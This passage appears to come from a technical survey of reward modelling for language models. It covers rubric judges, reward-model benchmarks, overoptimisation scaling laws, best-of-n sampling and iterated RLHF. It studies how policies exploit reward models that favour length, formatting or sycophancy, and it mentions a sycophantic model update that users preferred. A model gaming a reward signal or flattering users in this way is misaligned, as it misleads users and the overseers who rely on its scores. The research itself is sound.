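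Recorded criteria and reasons show the builder what the annotator cared about, but the model still needs varied answers to learn to recognise it. If every answer with useful background is also long, a model can predict the background ratings just by measuring length.

### Weights that change with the context

Separate ratings need a rule for combining them. The usual one is a weighted sum:

score(x, y, z) = Σ wₖ(z)·cₖ(x, y),

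where cₖ is the answer's score on criterion k and wₖ(z) is the weight of that criterion in context z. With the ratings above, a crossword solver and a traveller might have these weights:

| Context | Correctness | Brevity | Background | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Travel | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The ranking reverses although no rating has changed. B's lead over A is 3 × (weight of background − weight of brevity), so B wins whenever background has the larger weight. The weight of correctness cancels out, so this pair gives no evidence about it.

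A builder can collect the ratings once and change only the weights for a new context. If only the choices were recorded, the traveller's preference for B would not show which answer suits the crossword. Each comparison in Pitis and colleagues' reversal dataset has one stated criterion, which in effect gets all the weight.

### Ratings and choices on identical answers

Ratings and choices usually come from different datasets, so a difference in results may come from the requests or the answers rather than the type of judgment. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by collecting both for the same answers. Annotators first rated each of two answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose between the answers on the six-grade scale that HelpSteer3 also uses, and explained why. After filtering, 7,118 pairs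 remained.

The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, perhaps partly because the same people gave both. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating on the five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so a choice can capture differences that the rating misses.

Wang and colleagues trained judges on each kind of record, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For ratings, the model learned to predict the number. For choices, they compared three losses, where d is the winner's score minus the loser's and m is the recorded strength, from 1 to 3:

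- plain: −log σ(d)
- margin: −log σ(d − m)
- scaled: −m·log σ(d)

For a strong preference (m = 3) and a gap of d = 1, the standard loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss pushes the model towards a gap of at least 3. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair three times. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and, separately, on its Chat-Hard category, which contains difficult comparisons of general conversation.

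| What the judge learned from | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Choice, plain loss | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Choice and strength, margin loss | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Choice and strength, scaled loss | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness rating, then choice and strength, scaled loss | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| Written reason, then choice | 88.1% | 82.2% |
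| Choice only, in the same format as the reasons | 90.0% | 80.0% |

RewardBench has 2,985 items, which gives these overall scores a standard error of about half a point, so ratings and choices did equally well once the training made good use of preference strength. Combining them did slightly better than using either alone, which fits the finding that each contains information the other lacks. The overall score doesn't isolate surface features, so these results don't show which kind of record best keeps a judge from relying on length.

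With helpfulness ratings, a developer can also discard every answer below some level, because a model trained on them gives scores that have a fixed meaning and usually fall between 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues report that their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, with no fixed meaning.

Written reasons did worst. The last two rows of the table compare a judge that reads both answers and names the winner with one that writes a reason first. Learning to write the reason lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 88.1%. The researchers suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out itself than by imitating people's explanations. However, most of the loss came from mathematics and code, where accuracy fell from 90.9% to 84.9%. On Chat-Hard, which is closest to the training data, the reasons may have helped slightly. The researchers also caution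 that other data could give a different result, because their dataset was small and annotators wrote their reasons without a fixed structure.

### Judges that write criteria before deciding

A fixed rubric can't fit every request, so some judges write new criteria for each one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reads the request and the answers, writes a set of principles, uses them to criticise each answer, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. In the main stage of training, the judge earns 1 point if it gives its highest score to the answer labelled best and loses 1 point otherwise. Nothing checks the principles separately, so if the label favours a longer but worse answer, the judge can earn the point by writing a principle that praises thoroughness.

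Before training this judge, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. On Chat-Hard, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles, 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with a filtered set. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller model, scored 59.1% with none, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered set. They conclude that self-written principles barely help but good ones do. However, Gemma gained 4.9 points from its own principles. The evidence that good principles help is also weaker than it looks, because the filter kept principles whose scores matched the correct answer to the same test item. Some of the gain may come from using the answer to choose the principles.

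The trained judge gives better evidence. It averaged 69.9% over four tests, and 67.5% when it did not write principles. The researchers also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on all the data it could use, starting from the same model.

| Test | Bradley–Terry model | Judge that writes principles |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7% | 59.8% |
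| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 64.7% |

This judge improved when it wrote principles, but the simpler model predicted human votes better. Sampling the judge 32 times and adding up the scores raised its average to 71.0%, but raised its result on human preferences to only 65.3%.

### Rubrics derived from comparisons

Builders can also infer criteria from choices. For *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a request, two answers and the label, and asked it to write a rubric that explained the difference. Each rubric contains hard rules stated in the request and principles that the request leaves unstated. The same model then judged the pair with the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the label. They used the rubrics they kept to train one model to write a rubric from the request alone and another to apply it.

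In one example, the task was to write a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric listed this limit as a hard rule, and the new judge chose the shorter answer. Two other judges preferred the longer answer, which broke the limit, one because it was "more detailed". The rubric serves the same purpose as a conflict pair here because it includes a requirement that the longer answer fails.

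The gains were largest for this kind of request. The table compares the OpenRubrics judge with RM-R1, a family of judges that reason before deciding. The last column uses human labels.

| Judge | Average of ten scores | Precise instructions | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, writing rubrics without training | 57.7% | 8.1% | 60.8% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 61.7% | 20.6% | 65.2% |
| OpenRubrics, 8B | 70.1% | 34.4% | 67.0% |
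| RM-R1, 14B | 69.9% | 23.8% | 74.8% |

The OpenRubrics judge beat the 7B model by 8.4 points on average but by only 1.8 on HelpSteer3, where the 14B model was far ahead. Rubrics seem to help most when the request contains requirements a judge can check, and less when people judge general quality, as they did for HelpSteer3.

The filter also preserves mistakes in the labels. In the earlier example, judges who preferred longer answers got 60 of 100 conflict pairs wrong. For those 60, the filter would keep only rubrics that make the longer answer win. The labels for the science and medical questions in OpenRubrics came from reward models, so a rubric there may just describe a reward model's bias. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

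*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* derived its criteria from people's choices. In each of five rounds, a language model took ten labelled comparisons and proposed ten criteria that might explain them. It then merged the roughly fifty proposals into about a dozen. A chatbot given these criteria, but no weights for them, matched users' choices in 59.6% of comparisons, compared with 58.1% without the criteria. The regression model described earlier, which learned the weights from users' choices, reached 72.8%.

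That jump suggests that knowing how much each criterion counts is much more useful than knowing the criteria alone. But the largest weights were for headings and length, and with only the three criteria about the use of memories, learned weights reached 62.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from properties of the answer unrelated to memory, including surface features. Learning the weights can't show whether people were right to reward those properties.

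### Adding measured features to a reward model

Some researchers give a reward model such measurements directly. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add four to the text of each answer: its length, whether it is a refusal, how toxic it is and how similar its meaning is to the request. The score is

r(x, y) = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊙ f),

where h is the network's representation of the request and answer, f contains the four measurements, and w, φ and ψ are learned weights. The last term combines the text with the measurements, so that length, for example, can count for more in one conversation than in another.

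They tested ten language models on Anthropic's HH dataset using ROC-AUC, which measures how well scores separate winning responses from losing ones. Guessing gives 0.5. All ten models scored below 0.74 without the added features. Adding the features improved every model, and the best reached 0.84.

The features only partly track value. Length is a surface feature. Whether a refusal is right depends on whether the request is harmful. Low toxicity tracks value more closely, at least where annotators judged harmlessness. Similarity to the request measures whether an answer is on topic, but an on-topic answer can be false. Because the test choices also come from HH, the higher score shows that the features help predict what its annotators chose, but not whether they chose well.

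Adding length as an input may even strengthen a model's preference for it, because without conflict pairs the model learns to rely on whichever feature it represents more strongly. Ye and colleagues penalised scores that rise with length, while this method makes length easier for the model to use. A builder can inspect φ, but setting the weight for length to zero would not remove the preference, because the network can still detect length in the text.

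### Reasons that did not move the judge

People may give a reason that sounds good instead of the one that led to their choice. Someone who picked the longer answer because it looked thorough might write that it was more accurate. The experiment with HelpSteer2's written reasons doesn't test this, because reasons could make poor training data if they were sincere but mistaken, or if they were honest but uninformative.

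Hosking and colleagues similarly suspected their workers of finding errors to fit a first impression. Specific statements may be more reliable than broad ones, as requests for shorter answers were in the PRISM data. A builder can check a reason by showing the person who gave it two versions of an answer that differ only in the property they named. If the person doesn't choose the version that fits their stated reason, that reason probably wasn't the real one.

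A rubric also omits qualities its writers didn't think to include. A story can meet every criterion for imagery, originality and tone and still be dull. One way to address this is to record the overall choice alongside the criteria. The HelpSteer2 results offer some support for this, since annotators often preferred one of two equally rated answers and the best judge learned from both the ratings and the choices.

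Whoever scores the criteria can also be biased, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers were towards assertive answers. Narrow criteria reduce this problem when a program can check them, which is possible for a paragraph limit but not for the originality of imagery.

### When principles conflict

Criteria that are each reasonable can favour different answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. An accurate answer might list serious illnesses, a reassuring one might recommend rest, and a cautious one might only refer the user to a doctor. The annotator has to decide which principle comes first, and the recorded choice doesn't show which one they put first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes a similar argument about borderline cases, where a principle such as "avoid harm"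 doesn't determine in advance how much weight it should have against another.

To measure how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles for chatbots and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers followed each principle better, or whether neither did. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

- consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other;
- conflict: at least two principles favour different answers;
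- indifference: no principle favours either.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs from the harmlessness part of HH and from PKU-SafeRLHF. When the principles agreed, people still chose against them in 28.9% of cases in HH and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The researchers call such choices arbitrary, but the annotators may have cared about something missing from the list, or GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of cases in HH and 6.9% in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o's low rate is to be expected, because it had also judged the answers against the principles. The measure therefore depends partly on which model applies the principles.

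Rewriting the list doesn't easily remove conflicts. More principles leave fewer pairs undecided but create more disagreements, and more specific principles conflict less often but apply to fewer pairs. Instead, a builder can work out from the choices which principles the annotators put first. Buyl and colleagues estimate a weight for each principle so that

P(annotator sides with principle c over c′) = σ( w_c − w_c′ ).

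This applies the Bradley–Terry model to principles instead of answers. If annotators favor avoiding harm over being helpful in 80% of conflicts, the two principles' weights differ by log 4, or about 1.39.

A single weight per principle can hide how the priorities depend on the request. Suppose annotators choose avoiding harm in all 80 conflicts about dangerous requests and being helpful in all 20 about harmless ones. Avoiding harm again wins 80% of the time overall, although the annotators always made the same choice for each kind of request. Separate weights for each kind would reveal this but need far more data. If 15% to 20% of pairs contain a conflict, 1,000 comparisons include only 150 to 200 such pairs, while 21 principles can conflict in 210 combinations.

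## Testing whether a learned judge tracks value

Developers usually test a learned judge on pairs set aside at random before training. These pairs come from the same annotators, language models and requests as the training data, so a proxy such as length that predicts choices in the training data also predicts them in the test pairs. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, robots failed at their tasks even though their reward models ranked over 90% of held-out pairs correctly.

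### Stricter splits

A stricter test keeps a whole group out of the training data.

| Group kept out of training | What the test can expose |
|---|---|
| Requests | Memorised answers |
| Judges | The tastes of particular people |
| Source models | A preference for one model's style |
| Topics | Rules that hold in only one subject |
| Periods | Passing fashions and memorised famous items |

When a labeler ranks nine answers to one request, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. A random split puts most of those pairs in the training set, so both answers in a test pair nearly always appear in training too, compared with other answers. Keeping all the pairs from one request together, in either the training set or the test set, prevents this overlap.

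A builder can also hold out source models, testing the judge on answers from models absent from its training data. Suppose one popular model's answers beat other models' answers 80% of the time. A judge that simply picks answers in that model's style would score 80% on pairs that include it, but could only guess on pairs from other models. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that unfamiliar requests and unfamiliar answers both lowered accuracy, and that unfamiliar answers lowered it more. This suggests holding out source models if a builder can run only one such test. The drop can also be small. The InstructGPT reward models' accuracy fell by less than three points on labelers they had not learned from, and the citation judge of Tong and colleagues was no less accurate on papers from a later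 year.

A lower score doesn't prove that the judge follows a proxy, because the new group's pairs may be harder or its labels noisier. To check, a builder can train a second judge on part of the new group and test both judges on the rest of that group. If the second judge does much better, the first had learned something that doesn't apply to the new group. But splitting the data by group can't expose a proxy that works equally well in every group. If the labels favour long answers to the same degree across all human judges, models and periods, the test needs pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

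### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1,300 such tests, built from requests about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer to most requests, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the stronger model. For general knowledge, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors, which people then checked. They used programs and answer keys to determine which code and mathematics answers were right.

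Each answer comes in three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones. In the general-knowledge part, short right answers average 40 tokens, while formatted wrong answers average 489.

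One request concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" incorrectly replacing "superposition". A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

The table shows three results from the October 2024 release.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
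|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the best average accuracy, but it scored 46.6% on hard items, which is worse than guessing. If we treat its accuracies as choice probabilities in the earlier equation, a + b is 2.09 and a − b is −0.14, which gives content a weight of 0.98 and style a weight of 1.11. This rough estimate predicts 73% accuracy on normal items, close to the measured 74.7%. Liu and colleagues present the 46.6% as typical of leading models, although seven of the twenty models in their main table beat 50%. SOLAR did best on hard items and worst on easy ones, so it seems to prefer plain answers. A judge that ignores style should do about equally well on all three kinds of item.

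Scores on hard items have risen since, but scores on easy ones have often fallen. In September 2026, the model that Wang and colleagues trained on reweighted pairs reached 56.6% on hard items, but it lost about as much on easy items as it gained on hard ones. They compare it with SteerRM, which adjusts a trained model's internal features without retraining. In its main configuration, SteerRM gained 10.3 points on hard items and lost 5.5 on easy ones. They also describe the Skywork-Reward-V2 models as the most robust to length and formatting on this test.

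The evidence that RM-Bench predicts how useful a reward model will be in training is weaker. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between a reward model's RM-Bench score and the performance of language models trained with it, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. But they used only four reward models, and the 0.55 could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Every RM-Bench item also has a right answer, so the benchmark doesn't test taste in fiction. Testing that requires something like WritingPreferenceBench.

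### RewardBench 2

Public tests become less informative as developers tune their models to them. *RM-Bench* drew its requests from existing test sets, which developers may already have used. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results from the language models trained with them.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 1,865 newly collected requests. About 70% are unpublished messages that people had sent to chatbots, and the researchers checked for overlap with twenty common tests. For most requests, the judge has to pick the one right answer from four, so guessing scores 25%.

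One of the six parts tests precise instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u". In another part, the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered request. The Ties part contains prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A good judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gaps among the right ones. Comparing these gaps can expose an arbitrary preference for "red" over "green".

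Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a judge to rank the right answer above three wrong answers instead of one. A judge that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

When Malik and colleagues released the test in June 2025, they reported that leading models scored below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% on mathematics. In the latest table, from a revision made in July 2025 or later, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first, with 84.1% overall, 66.3% on precise instructions and 77.6% on mathematics. But the test doesn't measure sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues found in models from the same series.

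RewardBench 2 scores predict well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several answers. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, their results correlated with these scores at 0.87. The scores are less reliable for predicting how well a reward model trains a language model. When the researchers used 17 reward models for training, all those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% produced similarly good results, provided that they shared the language model's origins and had learned from similar requests. Otherwise the language model performed much worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve it at all.

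### Picking the best of many answers

The other way to test a judge is to optimise its score and measure whether the resulting answers are better by an independent standard. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this for checking corrections. Optimisation finds answers the judge overrates, including ones too rare to affect a fixed test. The simplest form is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest.

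Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as n grows. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and the starting model's usual answers. For best-of-n sampling,

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and they found that the true quality of the chosen answers follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The starting model's average quality is set to zero. The α term is the initial gain from following the judge, and the β term is the growing loss from its errors. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2.5, or roughly n = 1,400, for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

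| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True quality (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few answers. After the peak, the judge's own score keeps rising while true quality falls, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. The fall is slow here because d grows so slowly with n. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, and its curve has a different form:

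R(d) = d(α − β log d).

They attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, length may indicate quality throughout the training data but not in answers longer than any it contains. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons improved true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data did not. Penalizing drift from the starting model stopped the drift earlier but didn't improve true quality at any given distance from that model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

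These experiments used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Its scores counted as "true" quality, and it also labelled the training pairs for the smaller reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. If the larger model overvalued length, longer answers would count as real improvements. The curve therefore shows how a smaller model's scores depart from the larger model's, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually want.

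Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a different check. Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one preference model and scored it with both. A gap between the scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data. The check would not detect a preference for length that appears in both halves, because that preference would raise both scores.

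### What later studies changed

The curve that describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The curve had half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

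Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the allowed divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Even if p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The bound also implies that K should grow with log M. Since the divergence in best-of-n sampling is close to log n − 1, a builder with ten times as many comparisons could choose from roughly ten times as many answers.

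The formula fits the experimental results well (R² of 0.992), though a plain logarithm of M fits almost as well (0.990). A 70-billion-parameter reward model again supplied both the labels and the measure of quality. The theory also assumes that the labels favour better answers on average and that each answer's quality is independent of the others'. It doesn't cover a dataset in which length and value always occur together, where more comparisons would not help.

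When answers can be checked, no model is needed to define quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the results of picking the highest-scoring answer then depend on the tails of the judge's scores, the rare, very high scores it gives to right and wrong answers. Suppose half the answers are right, and each group's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. The judge ranks 71% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer correctly. But about one answer in 390 scores above 4, and 74% of those are wrong. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of several hundred answers will therefore often get a wrong one, even though the judge's pairwise accuracy is fairly good.

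Stories have no answer key, so tests of judges for fiction still rely on a model's judgments. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treated the judgments of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for Reddit stories as correct. The smaller judges came from the same model family and were trained on that model's labels. The researchers warn that some of the measured advantage could reflect tendencies the models share instead of human preference. A follow-up check doesn't resolve this concern, because it used another judge from the same family and only 40 requests per setting.

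### Why an accurate judge can be a poor teacher

A language model can learn slowly from a judge that ranks every answer correctly if the judge's scores are too close together. Suppose the model writes two kinds of answer equally often. A judge that scores them 0.50 and 0.51 ranks them as accurately as one that scores them 0 and 1, but the score difference that the model learns from is only a hundredth as large.

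Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this difference as reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the language model's current answers. They prove that, with other factors held constant, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. To test this, they trained judges on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, and built another judge with perfect rankings but compressed scores. A reward model again served as the true reward, and they put all the judges on the same scale.

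| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

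By the theorem, the minimum time for the compressed judge is about 1.8 times that for the judge in the first row. In the experiment, true quality did rise much more slowly under the compressed judge than under less accurate judges. One learned judge even beat the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training, though, true quality under a learned judge levelled off sooner than under the true reward, and sometimes fell.

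Reward variance correlated with the early gain in true quality at 0.83, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but there were only a few judges, and the researchers had deliberately built one to be accurate but slow. High variance is not enough either. Among four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most but did not produce the best answers. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model being trained.

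These results apply when a judge is used for training. When it just picks the best of n answers, only its ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal. For training, a developer should also measure the variance of the judge's scores and its accuracy on answers from the model to be trained. Of the three judges, the one that was most accurate on UltraFeedback answers was the least accurate on the model's own answers.

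### New comparisons on the optimised answers

Training changes the language model's answers, so a judge that rated the early answers accurately may misjudge later ones. Developers can collect new comparisons between the trained model's answers, retrain the judge and optimise the model again. If people reject long, empty answers that the old judge overrated, the new data will include the conflict pairs that the original data lacked.

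Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of repeated collection. With the illustrative values α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, one round would give a gain of 5.4 and four rounds would give 8.2. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed. Neither assumption was tested in the paper.

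In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, using new answers to 1,000 instructions each time. Overoptimisation decreased each round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Training the judge on comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was most reliable, because models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

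A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't measure the cost of human labels. At the £0.60 per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid, 1,000 comparisons would cost £600 per round. At the $9 that Wen and colleagues paid for some judgements of programs, 1,000 judgements would cost $9,000. Neither figure includes recruitment, checking or the delay between rounds. Retraining the judge on all the data also takes more computation, because it processes 10,000 pairs over four rounds, compared with 4,000 if it uses only the latest data.

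New comparisons can't correct a bias that the people making them share. People who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 preferred it to the old version, so a new round of their choices could have reinforced the fault. Wolf and colleagues ruled out such a bias by design, using the same reward model to label the data and to measure success. Correct labels don't guarantee success either. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds with correct labels and still got poor behaviour.

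A builder can also use each new round of comparisons to test the old judge before training on them. If the judge agreed with 75% of human choices in its original test but only 55% of those between optimised answers, it may no longer judge the model's current answers reliably. Some drop is likely anyway, because the optimised answers may be closer in quality. Retraining the judge on half the new comparisons and testing it on the other half shows how much of the lost agreement new data can recover.
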